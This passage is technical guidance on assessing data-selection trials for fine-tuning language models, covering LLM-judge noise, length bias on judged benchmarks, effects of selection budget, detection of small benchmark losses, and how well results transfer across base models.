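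Training on low-scoring examples shows whether the score carries any information. Necula and colleagues did this by training on the bottom, middle and top thirds of each pool. Their LLM judge graded only 100 answers at each stage, and its grades were too noisy to distinguish most of the thirds, so a trial needs more than 100 judged prompts.

A gain on a judged benchmark may come from longer answers. To test this, *reWordBench* (2025) compared two systems only on prompts where their answers differed in length by no more than three tokens. One system still won 52% to 58% of the comparisons, depending on the setting. The restriction left only 100 to 250 pairs, too few to distinguish 52% from an even split. A developer using this method therefore needs to start with a large set of prompts.

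### What a small trial leaves open

The ranking of selection methods can change with the budget, meaning the number of examples selected. Nayak and colleagues compared several ways of choosing examples with LESS's gradients. Cycling through the target examples and taking the closest match for each worked best for small sets, while methods that matched the targets' overall distribution did better for large ones. On a different pool, Dolci Instruct, no method showed a consistent trend with budget. A small trial can also understate how useful selection would be at a larger scale. Ivison and colleagues suggest that some methods may become worthwhile only at scales beyond the usual test of choosing 10,000 examples from 200,000. Running the trial at two budgets may reveal a trend, but can't guarantee that it will continue at larger ones.

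Small losses are also hard to rule out, especially on short benchmarks. If HumanEval results varied as much as they did for Qwen2 in Xia and colleagues' experiments, a trial with five random runs and one selected run would miss any loss smaller than about nine of the 164 problems.

The results of a trial on one base model may not hold for its successor. When Cai and colleagues ranked datasets by their results with Qwen2.5 and again with Qwen3, the rankings correlated at 0.90 for math but only 0.28 for programming and −0.32 for general tasks. They compared only datasets already among the best, which makes changes in rank more likely. Still, a developer who moves to a new base model should repeat the trial, especially if the model is for programming or general use.
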